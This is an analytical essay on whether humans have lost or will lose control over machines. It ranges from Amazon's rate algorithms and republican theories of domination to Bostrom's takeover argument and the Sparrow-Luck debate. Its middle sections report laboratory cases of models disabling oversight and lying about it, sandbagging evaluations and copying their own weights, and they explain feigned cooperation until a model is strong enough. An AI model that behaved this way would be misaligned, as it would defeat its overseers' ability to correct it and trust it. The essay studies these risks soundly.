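# Whether humans have already lost control over machines: domination, agency and control

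## The question and the three concepts it turns on

Whether people still control the machines they build is an old question with two familiar answers. Some writers expect machines to take control from humans at some future moment. Others say humans have already lost control and live under the power of machines, of organisations made up of people and machines, or of a technical and economic order that nobody directs. This report calls the first answer the future-event reading and the second the present-tense reading. Their supporters disagree about some facts, but much of the argument depends on the different meanings they give to domination, agency and control.

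Both sides could cite the same Amazon warehouse as evidence. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years on an ethnography of such warehouses, reading workers' online forums and interviewing 16 workers. In these warehouses, algorithms generate a productivity rate and a real-time pace, a handheld device records what each worker does, and managers use the resulting scores as grounds for sanctions or dismissal. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, describes a worker named Aleah who does not really know how the software calculates her "rate", but knows she has to keep up an acceptable pace to avoid coaching and possible discipline. The US Senate's HELP Committee, which handles labour matters, rejected Amazon's claim that it sets no quotas and listed separate limits on the number of tasks per hour, the time for each task, and the time a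 worker may spend without one. In October 2026 a European Parliament delegation visited three Amazon sites in Germany and Poland. Workers told its members that opaque algorithms keep raising the targets, while management denied monitoring individuals, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026).

Someone who says that Aleah is "already ruled by machines" can mean that software, not anyone in the building, chose her pace for the next hour, and that she can't argue with it. The economist Yanis Varoufakis calls such systems "algo-bosses". In his example, the software assigns work and cuts hours, and workers typically can't contest its decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) treats this as a possible case of mastery without a master.

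The other description is that a firm manages her. Amazon decided to use the software, decided what it should reward, and could switch it off. There is some evidence that people in Amazon's warehouses can still overrule software. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* relays a Business Insider report that managers repeatedly overrode a new system for staffing their areas because they trusted their own judgment more. But that system directs managers, and their freedom to ignore it doesn't let Aleah ignore her rate. The managers' freedom may not last either. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* quotes an Amazon planning document that makes "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026; Amazon replied that the story's premise was wrong and that it is piloting the tools to give managers better information. Legislatures also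 have some influence over the pace of work. Seven US states have passed laws that make warehouse operators disclose their quotas, as The Legal 500's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* (2026) reports, and Rhode Island's, which takes effect in January 2027, requires at least two days' notice before an employer changes one.

Supporters of either description can accept all of this. They disagree about who or what has power over Aleah, whether she can check that power, and whether a switch that somebody else holds counts as human control.

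### An event or a condition, and for whom

"Have we lost control?" can refer to an event or a condition, and the two call for different evidence. An event, such as a coup, happens at a particular time, so we can deny it by showing that nothing of the kind has taken place. A condition, such as debt or a country's dependence on imported grain, holds over a period and usually by degrees. To judge whether it holds, we have to look at how things stand now, and the answer may be that we have lost control to some extent.

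People confuse events and conditions partly because the two are connected. An event can start a condition, as when a conquest begins an occupation, but a condition can also build up without any event. A town may come to depend on a single employer over thirty years, and no resident could name the day it lost its independence. So the fact that nothing has happened yet doesn't answer someone who asserts a condition, nor does saying that we already depend on machines for everything answer someone who fears an event. In the warehouse, it would be an event if Amazon removed its managers' power to override the staffing software. Aleah's life under the rate is a condition, and it would be much the same the day before that change and the day after.

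The answer also depends on who "we" are. Aleah cannot change her rate, her manager can overrule some recommendations, Amazon can replace the software, and a legislature can restrict Amazon. Humans control the machine if it is enough that some humans do, but not if "humans" has to include the people whose pace the machine sets. Even Amazon's power is limited, since it can switch off its own software but not its competitors'.

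The word "machines" also has narrower and wider meanings. In the narrowest sense, the machine is the program that calculates the rate. A wider sense includes the scanners, the disciplinary rules and the managers who apply them. This combination of people, rules and machines working together is called a sociotechnical system. Some writers widen the word further to include the whole company, or the market in which slow delivery loses customers. With each wider meaning, the claim that machines rule us becomes easier to defend but less specific to machines. Proof that large companies escape the control of their own members would be important, but it would not yet be a result about software.

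### First definitions

Domination, as a working definition, means standing under a power that one does not control and that can interfere with one's choices. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the idea its best-known formula in 1997. One agent dominates another to the extent that it has

1. a capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in certain choices open to the other.

The word "capacity" means that someone can dominate another without ever interfering. Pettit calls interference "arbitrary" when it depends only on the interferer's decision and nothing forces that decision to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. A tax that citizens can effectively contest is interference, but it isn't arbitrary. The third clause allows domination to be partial, so an employer may dominate a worker in her choices about when to rest but have no power over how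 she votes.

The standard illustration of domination is a kindly slave owner who never gives an order. The man he owns gets up when he likes, picks his own work and keeps what he earns. If liberty is simply the absence of interference, the view Isaiah Berlin made famous, this man is free as long as his owner leaves him alone. Pettit and the other neorepublicans, who revived an older republican tradition of thought about liberty, say he is not free, because the owner could sell him tomorrow without anyone's consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neorepublicans say the harm lies in what the owner is able to do, whatever he is willing to do. Republican freedom is the absence of domination in this sense.

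Parts of the formula fit the warehouse easily. Amazon can interfere with Aleah's choices about how fast to move and when to stop. If she doesn't know how the software produces her rate, she can't easily contest it, and a notice law gives her more information but no say. Other parts fit less well, because she can resign, courts and legislatures limit what her employer may do, and theorists dispute how much power domination requires. Neorepublicans also hold that only agents can dominate, so on their view the rate software dominates Aleah only if it is an agent. If it isn't, she has a human or corporate master, or none. Other theorists drop this requirement and speak of structural domination by institutions, norms or markets.

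An agent is something that acts on representations of the world in pursuit of goals. A shift manager is an agent when she believes the packing line is short of people, wants the parcels out by six o'clock and moves two workers across. The conveyor belt is not an agent, because it has no representation of where the parcels are going. The neorepublican test is somewhat stricter and requires a general ability to act intentionally on beliefs and desires. Rate-setting software is harder to classify than the manager or the belt. It holds data about the worker and uses them to adjust a target, but it is far from obvious that it has desires. Whether Amazon as a whole passes the test depends on what makes an organisation more than a crowd.

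Control is the ability to bring something into the state one wants and to correct it when it departs from that state. A woman running a bath controls its temperature if she can feel when the water is too hot and can turn the tap. If she loses either ability, she has lost control, even if the water happens to come out right.

Control and domination are different, though writers on both sides conflate them. A lorry whose brakes fail on a hill is out of control but dominates nobody. Software that does exactly what its owner wants is under control, which can make it a good instrument for dominating the people it directs. So it may be true that humans are in charge of the system, and this may still give Aleah no comfort. Even if her complaint is sound, it is not evidence that the system has escaped human control.

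### Butler's letter of 1863

Both readings appear, a page apart, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in the New Zealand newspaper The Press on 13 June 1863. Samuel Butler, who later wrote the satirical novel *Erewhon*, signed it "Cellarius". Butler applied Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern* and remarked that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants. He argued that people do for machines what natural selection does for living things, and that they are daily giving machines a self-regulating power that will serve them as intellect has served humans. He predicted that man would eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

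Butler expected the machines to be good masters. Because they would depend on humans for repair and reproduction, they would have good reason to treat them well, and people would probably be better off tame than wild. He still called this slavery. His machines resemble the kindly slave owner, though he wrote more than a century before Pettit's formula.

Butler's letter describes human subservience to machines as both already under way and still to come. He writes that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them", a condition that deepens by degrees, but he also predicts a time when machines will hold "the real supremacy over the world". As a test, he proposes that people destroy every machine at once. If someone objects that this is impossible, he argues, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

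Butler's test moves too quickly from dependence to slavery. A city could not remove its water pipes either, but its inhabitants are not slaves to them. Depending on a thing doesn't show that it has the power to interfere with anyone's choices, let alone that it is an agent. The test does identify a limited loss of control, because people who cannot do without their machines have given up the bluntest way of correcting them, which is to get rid of them.

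It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant any of it. He reworked the idea into the chapter on machines in *Erewhon*, and when readers took that chapter for mockery of Darwin, he wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 that he had only wanted to show how one can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion. That remark concerns the chapter and not the newspaper letter, but it is a good reason not to treat Butler as a prophet, as people still do. TechSpot reported that the letter returned to social media in January 2025, when Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy posted it to show how old the debate about pausing AI is.

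### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, raised seriously the worry that Butler had raised in satire. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture printed in *Science* on 6 May, Wiener (1960) argued against the common reassurance that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore always remain open to human interference.

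Wiener's evidence was programs that learned to play checkers. Such a program stops from time to time, goes back over the record of past games and changes the weight it gives to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener wrote in 1960 that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, and he was describing machines that already existed.

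Wiener's general argument does not depend on the machine being cleverer than people. He granted that humans may in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but if it works faster than its operators can follow, they may understand what it did only after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to be useful. Human action, he said, is feedback action, which needs information as well as force. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no information about where his limbs are. An operator can likewise have a working off switch and not know until too late that he should press it. The owner of a factory programmed for maximum output of bottles might go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in efficiently once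 the machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the press cast Wiener as a better-educated Butler. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will. He argued that its apparent "intentions" are those of the programmer, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer set. Anyone who disagrees, he said, must believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion too.

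Most of Samuel's reply does not address Wiener's main argument, because Samuel makes a point about agency and Wiener's argument is about control. The bottle factory has no will of its own and serves only its owner's purpose, yet the owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel's point does count against another passage, in which Wiener compares the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who comes to direct his Roman master, because the danger there seems to come from a mind with goals of its own. The point would also matter a great deal to neorepublicans, who hold that a thing without intentions cannot dominate anyone.

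In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and his later preoccupation with automation almost paranoid. But Samuel also quoted a 1952 paper in which Wiener agreed with him about the will. Wiener wrote there that the dangers from machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", though a machine can act on these very quickly.

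### Five views

Later writers have divided the two readings further, mostly according to who or what rules. In the first row, "superintelligence" means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

| View | Who or what rules | Whom | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control is a future event | A superintelligence, or AI systems that humans can no longer stop | Humanity as a whole | Not yet; the change would be recognisable |
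| Organisations of people and machines already escape human control | Companies, states and similar bodies | Their own members and everyone they affect | Since such bodies grew large, well before AI |
| Some people dominate others through machines | The owners and operators of the machines | Workers, users and others under the machines' direction | Since each system came into use |
| Technology and markets dominate without a master | Nobody; a technical or economic order | Everyone, owners and managers included | Since industrialisation, on most accounts |
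| Control is slipping away by degrees | Possibly nobody; institutions come to need people less | Humanity, some groups sooner than others | No single date; a process under way or about to begin |

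## The view that loss of control is a future event

People who expect machines to take control in the future can accept the whole account of Aleah's warehouse, because Amazon could still change her rate tomorrow. They fear a machine that nobody could change. They hold that no such machine exists yet, and that people could recognise the difference if one arrived.

### The argument in four steps

The worry that humans will lose control of machines is about as old as computing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing cited Butler's *Erewhon* when he mentioned the possibility, in a piece published after his death. Most people now rely on an argument that began with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even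 the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and that one could do the same. The resulting "intelligence explosion", as Good called it, would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

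It is easy to read past Good's proviso, but it leaves people depending on the machine for advice about how to control the machine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined at length what would happen if the proviso failed. In outline, the case that he and later writers make is this:

1. Machines come to exceed human abilities in nearly every field that matters.
2. They pursue goals that humans did not intend.
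3. They gain the means to resist correction, and their goals give them a reason to use those means.
4. Humans cannot undo the change.

Step 1 could happen without Good's explosion. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales describes two more ordinary feedback loops. AI tools help researchers build better AI tools, and profits from AI pay for research that makes AI more profitable. Bales admits that diminishing returns could weaken both loops. But AI systems already far exceed people at many games and at predicting the structure of proteins, and if progress continues, they could do so at many other tasks.

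Step 2 rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His well-known example is an AI built to make paperclips that uses human beings as raw material. Its makers asked for paperclips and left out everything else they wanted. The same kind of failure has already happened on a small scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing people that it was right, but did not make its answers more accurate.

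Step 3 of the argument concerns control. A machine with almost any goal will achieve more if it has money, computing power and other resources, and if nobody switches it off or changes the goal. So machines with very different goals should tend to seek the same means, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. They need not hate people or fear death to do so. Bostrom adds that a machine too weak to resist would do best to cooperate until it was strong enough. If so, a machine's good behaviour during testing is poor evidence that its goals are good.

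Step 4 follows if the machine's advantage over everyone else becomes large enough. People usually learn to control a technology from its failures, as when engineers fitted better valves after boilers burst. But a system that can defeat one attempt at correction can probably defeat the next, so people would not get to learn from this mistake. On this argument, loss of control would therefore be an event after which humans could no longer correct their errors with the machine.

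Bostrom's scenario assumes more than Wiener's. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without resisting him, but Bostrom's machine resists, so Samuel's objection that machines have no will of their own seems a greater threat to Bostrom's argument. The usual reply is that the machine doesn't need a will in Samuel's sense and only has to select actions because they promote some outcome. Some philosophers respond that even this requires a body and a place in a social world, because nothing could matter to the machine without them. Bales doubts that having the relevant kind of goal requires so much, and he thinks it unclear whether future systems would lack these things anyway.

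Each of the four steps is open to doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yann LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", but Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for their work on AI, take it seriously. Bales guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of the argument and partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk.

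Recent writers also describe loss of control as something that could still happen. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list uncontrolled AI as a threat to national security alongside rival states and terrorists. They warn that if one state lost control of its AI while rushing for superiority, it would endanger all the others. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival project that looks destabilising, by cyberattack or even by a physical strike on data centres. This makes sense only if outsiders can still stop such a project. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on new data centres, has said that superintelligent AI "could become independent of human control" (quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), which argues against the moratorium). Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human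 Sovereignty*, writes that we are approaching a point at which key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines.

### What the official definitions require

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on how it is defined, and official definitions differ. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control scenarios as involving "one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, can perform a wide variety of tasks.

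The word "anyone's" makes the definition demanding. If a company can't stop its model but the government can cut off the electricity, somebody still has control. The clause about recovery is also demanding, but it doesn't require the loss to be permanent, since control that is "extremely costly" to regain can still be regained. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole scheme for responding to incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It also praises the definition for limiting the term to catastrophic and existential risks, but the definition doesn't quite do that. A program that copied itself onto so many computers that nobody could remove it, and then did little except waste electricity, would meet the definition without causing a catastrophe. The definition doesn't require global scale either, although Bengio and colleagues say they concentrate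 on particularly severe scenarios.

The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a worse definition. It described "hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Nothing in the present can count as loss of control under that definition, whereas under the 2026 wording, whether control has already been lost depends on the evidence.

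The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a much less demanding definition. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments, released in July 2025, for companies that have to comply with the EU's AI Act. Loss of control is one of four risks that these companies must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The drafters' definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, covers the risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss need not be permanent or global, so this definition alone could cover one company's engineers losing control of a model for an afternoon. However, the Code also classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and under the AI Act a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and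 be able to spread. Difficulty of reversal is only one of several features that the drafters list as contributing to such a risk.

So neither definition requires that the loss be global, and only the Report's comes close to requiring that it be permanent. The gap between them matters. Developers can shut their models down, but they can't reliably direct them in every respect, since present systems sometimes produce outputs that conflict with what developers and users intended. A strict reader of the Code could therefore say that some of the control it describes is missing today. (Whether anyone has *lost* it is less clear, because developers may never have had it.)

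Other definitions fall between these two. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes one from the Institute for Security and Technology, under which control is lost once a system's operator can no longer prevent unintended outcomes or return the system to a safe state. It also quotes an AI policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot getting past a guardrail is technically a loss of control event. It treats loss of control as a matter of degree, whereas the founding literature on AI safety treated it mainly as a threshold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition clear enough to act on, though it notes that California's Senate Bill 53 makes loss of control one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that people usually mean a takeover by capable, misaligned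 AI, and objects that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

Anyone who says that humans haven't yet lost control of AI should therefore say what they mean by loss of control. The claim is most defensible in the Report's sense, in which loss of control means that nobody has control and getting it back is close to impossible.

### Why nothing today is supposed to qualify

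Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must be inclined to use this ability, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. A customer service chatbot, for instance, has far fewer opportunities than a system that can rent computing power and run its own code.

The evidence Bengio and colleagues had in February 2026 was mixed. In one laboratory study, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Other models scored unusually low on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. One model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new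 servers. But AI agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of what they had done, and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. When models did misbehave, they usually failed at something basic or researchers caught them. A real loss of control would require a system to combine several such abilities over a long period outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems couldn't do this and posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

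Part of this judgement quickly became outdated. It came before the summer of 2026, when it emerged that AI agents under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Bengio and colleagues themselves reported that the length of task an agent could complete had been doubling about every seven months. The future-event reading is therefore becoming harder to defend by pointing to the incompetence of present systems.

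The better reason for thinking that loss of control is still in the future is that people can still correct AI systems. A developer who dislikes what a model does can cut off access to it, train it further or replace it, and the model can't run unless someone supplies chips and electricity. Under the Report's definition, an AI agent's escape from a test isn't a loss of control if engineers can find the agent and shut it down without too much expense or harm. The escape may still be alarming, and may be evidence that loss of control is closer.

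Humans can't stop, retrain or withdraw every system, although it is often said that they still can. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the company can't recall the copies. Somebody still controls each computer that runs a copy, but that doesn't mean anybody controls the model. As in the warehouse, "humans" also covers people in very different positions, and hardly any of them can retrain a leading model. Defenders of the future-event reading can reply that this is about the power some people have over others, and that a superintelligence that escaped its owners would be a different and larger problem.

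Bengio and colleagues deliberately discuss only what they call active loss of control. They set aside the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens without any system resisting them.

### When power for machines means less for people

Bales shows that if AI systems came to have a great deal of power, humans would not necessarily have less, because "power" has two meanings.

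*Power over* someone is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. An honourable basketball coach has power over her players, since she decides how they train and who plays where. But she doesn't disempower them, because she has their consent and uses her power for their good. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others and mostly leaves open what makes such power illegitimate.

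One party can dominate only if another is dominated, so this kind of power always comes at somebody's expense. Power to achieve things can grow without anyone else losing out, as when a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can her patients. The reasoning behind step 3 is about this second kind of power, since a machine would seek money and computing power because they are useful for almost any goal. Bales rightly calls it invalid to argue directly from "AI systems will gain power" to "humans will lose power", because the argument switches from one meaning of "power" to the other.

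Bales finds two ways to repair the argument. One is that an AI system might want power over people as a means to its other goals, since it could then use their labour and stop them from switching it off or building a rival. But this works only within a limited range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A system that is too weak can't control people, and one that is strong enough may gain nothing from their labour and have no reason to fear them. The argument is also simplest if force is more profitable than trade, which it often isn't. Countries can buy what other countries produce, which is usually cheaper and less risky than war. If an AI system attacked humans, they would probably fight back with the help of any AI systems they still controlled.

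The other repair doesn't assume that AI systems have any interest in controlling people. AI systems that gather land, factories and energy may leave too little for humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, gives the extreme version, in which the AI neither loves nor hates you but has another use for your atoms. This danger depends on the scope of the system's goals, not on the Goldilocks zone. A program that has to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute needs very few resources, while one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more.

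Besides domination, Bales distinguishes *incapacitation*, in which people lose the ability to build decent lives for themselves, from *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its say over how civilisation develops. One can happen without the other. Suppose humans keep the Earth and run it well while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Nobody on Earth is incapacitated, but humanity has almost no influence on the larger civilisation.

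Bales ends with ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment relies:

- **About goals:** some AI systems will be goal-driven; some of their goals will be broad in time and scale; humans won't have enough control over the goals to make them safe for human flourishing; and the goals will reward seeking power.
- **About means:** some of these systems will be much more capable than humans at the tasks that matter; they will outnumber humans; and humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
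- **About circumstances:** the Goldilocks zone exists; force will serve AI systems better than cooperation; and they will gather power in ways that cost other people theirs.

The case doesn't need all ten claims, and even together they wouldn't make disempowerment certain. Bales concludes that the case is fairly strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions are true, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative and the matter is unsettled. That seems fair, though some of the claims are less speculative than others. The claim about people voluntarily handing over power describes something they already do on a modest scale when they let AI systems trade shares, drive cars and operate military drones. So even if the takeover is a future event, people are already making some of the choices that would make it possible.

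### Sparrow's argument against friendly superintelligence

Bales assumes that the powerful AI systems don't care about human flourishing. He concentrates on cases in which they use their power over people, because he thinks it relatively clear that they would dominate humans in the sense that requires only the ability to use it. In 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered the case Bales leaves aside, a superintelligence that wishes us well.

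His starting point is a remark from 1970 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we were lucky the computers might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly. Sparrow's answer is that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in premises, and a slightly fuller version goes like this:

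1. We should want to be free.
2. Freedom requires the absence of domination, so if we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Something dominates us if it can interfere in our choices and we have no control over how it uses that ability.
4. A superintelligence, however friendly, could interfere in our choices, and we would have no control over how it used that ability.
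5. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
6. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Premises 2 and 3 come from Pettit. The superintelligence is in the position of the slave owner who never gives an order. Premise 4 comes from the people Sparrow is criticising, who worry about making superintelligence friendly because they expect it to be able to defeat any attempt to restrain it.

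Sparrow considers several ways people might remain free under a superintelligence. The machine might interfere only when this is in our interests, but so might a benevolent dictator, whose subjects would still be unfree. It might also ask people what they want and listen to their answers. Sparrow replies that a good government does this too, but its citizens are free because they can overthrow it as a last resort, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He also applies what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, as free citizens can. Humans would fail this test with the machine because they would always have a reason to humour it.

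The most promising way out is to build a machine that *could not* act against human interests, because its design made it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow accepts that this would preserve human freedom, but he has two doubts. The serious one is whether anyone could build such a machine. The other is whether a machine with such limits on its desires would be an agent or genuinely intelligent. This second doubt helps his opponents more than him, because neorepublicans hold that only agents can dominate, so they would have no complaint against a machine that isn't an agent.

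The argument is valid, and anyone who accepts Pettit's account of freedom and Bostrom's account of superintelligence will find it hard to avoid step 5. It also challenges the idea that the loss we should fear is a recognisable event. Living under a machine that could take over at will is a lasting condition, which might continue for centuries while the machine did whatever people asked. A further question is when such an ability starts to dominate anyone. Sparrow says he struggles to form an opinion on whether such a machine is coming.

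### Luck's reply

Morgan Luck tests the argument by replacing the superintelligence with God. He deliberately uses a minimal idea of God, borrowed from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God might never intervene in the world, but the comparison requires only that God could.

Luck considers each of Sparrow's reasons and finds that all but one apply equally well to God. God's goodness gives us no control over what God does. Even if God consulted us, we couldn't remove God from power or look God in the eye as an equal. The exception is Sparrow's doubt that the restricted machine is an agent, which is weaker in God's case because people don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent, even though a perfectly good God can't have immoral desires either. If Sparrow's argument is sound, it seems we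 should also want God not to exist.

The comparison with God doesn't refute the argument. Luck looked for a difference that would explain why the superintelligence dominates us and God doesn't, but he didn't find one, so premise 4 and step 5 stand. The comparison is a problem only for people who would like God to exist. A republican who finds the idea of an almighty ruler repellent can accept that God would dominate us too.

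Luck disputes premise 1, that we should want to be free. He describes two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humans create technologies that change and slowly corrupt them, until they decide to strike first at any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops them. Luck judges the second future better, even though the machine dominates humanity in it. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom rather than as much freedom as possible. Optimal freedom leaves room for a dominator that interferes only when this is right. In support, he cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of good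 care and intimacy.

The reply succeeds in part. Premise 1 can mean that freedom is one of the things we should want, or that we should want it whatever we must give up for it. Sparrow needs the stronger meaning to reach step 6 as a final verdict, and the two futures are a good counterexample to it. But if he retreats to the weaker meaning, he still has a serious reason against building a friendly superintelligence, one that other reasons would have to outweigh. He could accept this, since he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. Luck also says nothing that undermines step 5, since humans would be under a master on both men's accounts.

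The reply is weaker as practical advice. Swinburne's God is good by definition, but the goodness of a superintelligence would depend on its engineers. If they got it wrong, nobody could correct the mistake, which is also what Bostrom's argument concluded. Luck concedes that he isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator. The example of parents doesn't help him much either. Children usually grow out of their parents' power, and courts can take them away from parents who abuse it, but humans could not escape a superintelligence in either way.

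## The view that organisations of people and machines already escape human control

Sparrow and Luck argue about a machine that nobody has built. Other writers say that large organisations such as companies and states, together with the machines they use, are already superintelligences, and that a great many people work for one. On this view, humans lost control to something more capable than themselves some time ago, and few noticed because they expected to lose control to a robot.

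### From Wiener to Hillis

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, Wiener argued that an organisation can be a machine even without "brains of brass and thews of iron". If it uses people as cogs and levers rather than as responsible human beings, it matters little that they are flesh and blood, because whatever serves as part of a machine is part of a machine. His "machines of flesh and blood" were bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. He thought that such an organisation, like a metal machine, will give people the right answers only if they ask it the right questions. He had in mind W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death at the factory.

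A few pages earlier, though, Wiener discusses a "governing machine", imagined by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, that would predict how populations behave and guide the state accordingly. Wiener thought it far too crude to gain autonomous control over humanity. He said the real danger was that some people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Wiener therefore supports the claim that organisations can work like machines, but offers little support for the claim that nobody is in charge of them.

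The computer scientist Danny Hillis went further. In an essay for *Possible Minds*, a 2019 collection that takes Wiener's book as its starting point, he pointed out that the armies and corporations of Wiener's day already depended on telephones, telegraphs and tabulating machines. He called these combinations of people and information technology hybrid superintelligences. People worry that an AI will become extremely powerful and develop goals of its own, and Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, a talk to a group of scientists and scholars, said that this is "starting to happen already". With some help from writers close to him, his argument goes like this:

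1. Large organisations can do things that no individual can.
2. No member chooses how such an organisation behaves as a whole, not even the people at the top.
3. It acts increasingly through machines, which help it to grow, hold it together and leave its staff less room to depart from its rules.
4. Its goals differ from those of its founders, owners, staff and customers.
5. Nobody can control a thing that has many more possible states than they have themselves.
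6. So something more capable than any individual, with goals that aren't ours, is already beyond human control.

Most of the premises come with examples. A large company can track and lobby on the details of bills going through Congress in a way no citizen could. Nobody at Facebook decided to help conspiracy theorists find one another, but the business model had that effect. An employee could once ignore a company policy that made no sense or was unkind. Now that the policy is in the software, she often can't solve a customer's problem even if she wants to.

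When Hillis claimed that companies couldn't grow very big before information technology, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked about the East India Company. Hillis answered that it hadn't held together so tightly. Brooks later thought of a better answer, which was that the company's information technology was its clerks, who were taught to write and calculate in a uniform way so that one could replace another anywhere in its operations. This defends the third premise, but it also makes these hybrids centuries old, so whatever control humans lost to them wasn't lost to computers.

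### "No individual" and "no human"

Premise 5 comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, who called it the law of requisite variety. Suppose a system faces D possible disturbances and its regulator has R possible responses. If the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes, the regulator can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 100 disturbances and 20 responses, at least five outcomes remain possible. To guarantee a single outcome, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Hillis concludes that individuals cannot control very complicated organisations, and adds that heads of state constantly complain that people imagine they have such control.

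I think that's too quick, or rather the law is weaker than it sounds.

How much variety a controller needs depends on how much it is trying to control. A thermostat with only two states, on and off, can control a room's temperature because most of the countless possible states of the air make no difference to the temperature. Similarly, nobody could control everything Google does, but a court can forbid one practice without understanding the rest. The argument also concerns individuals, but people rarely try to control a large company alone.

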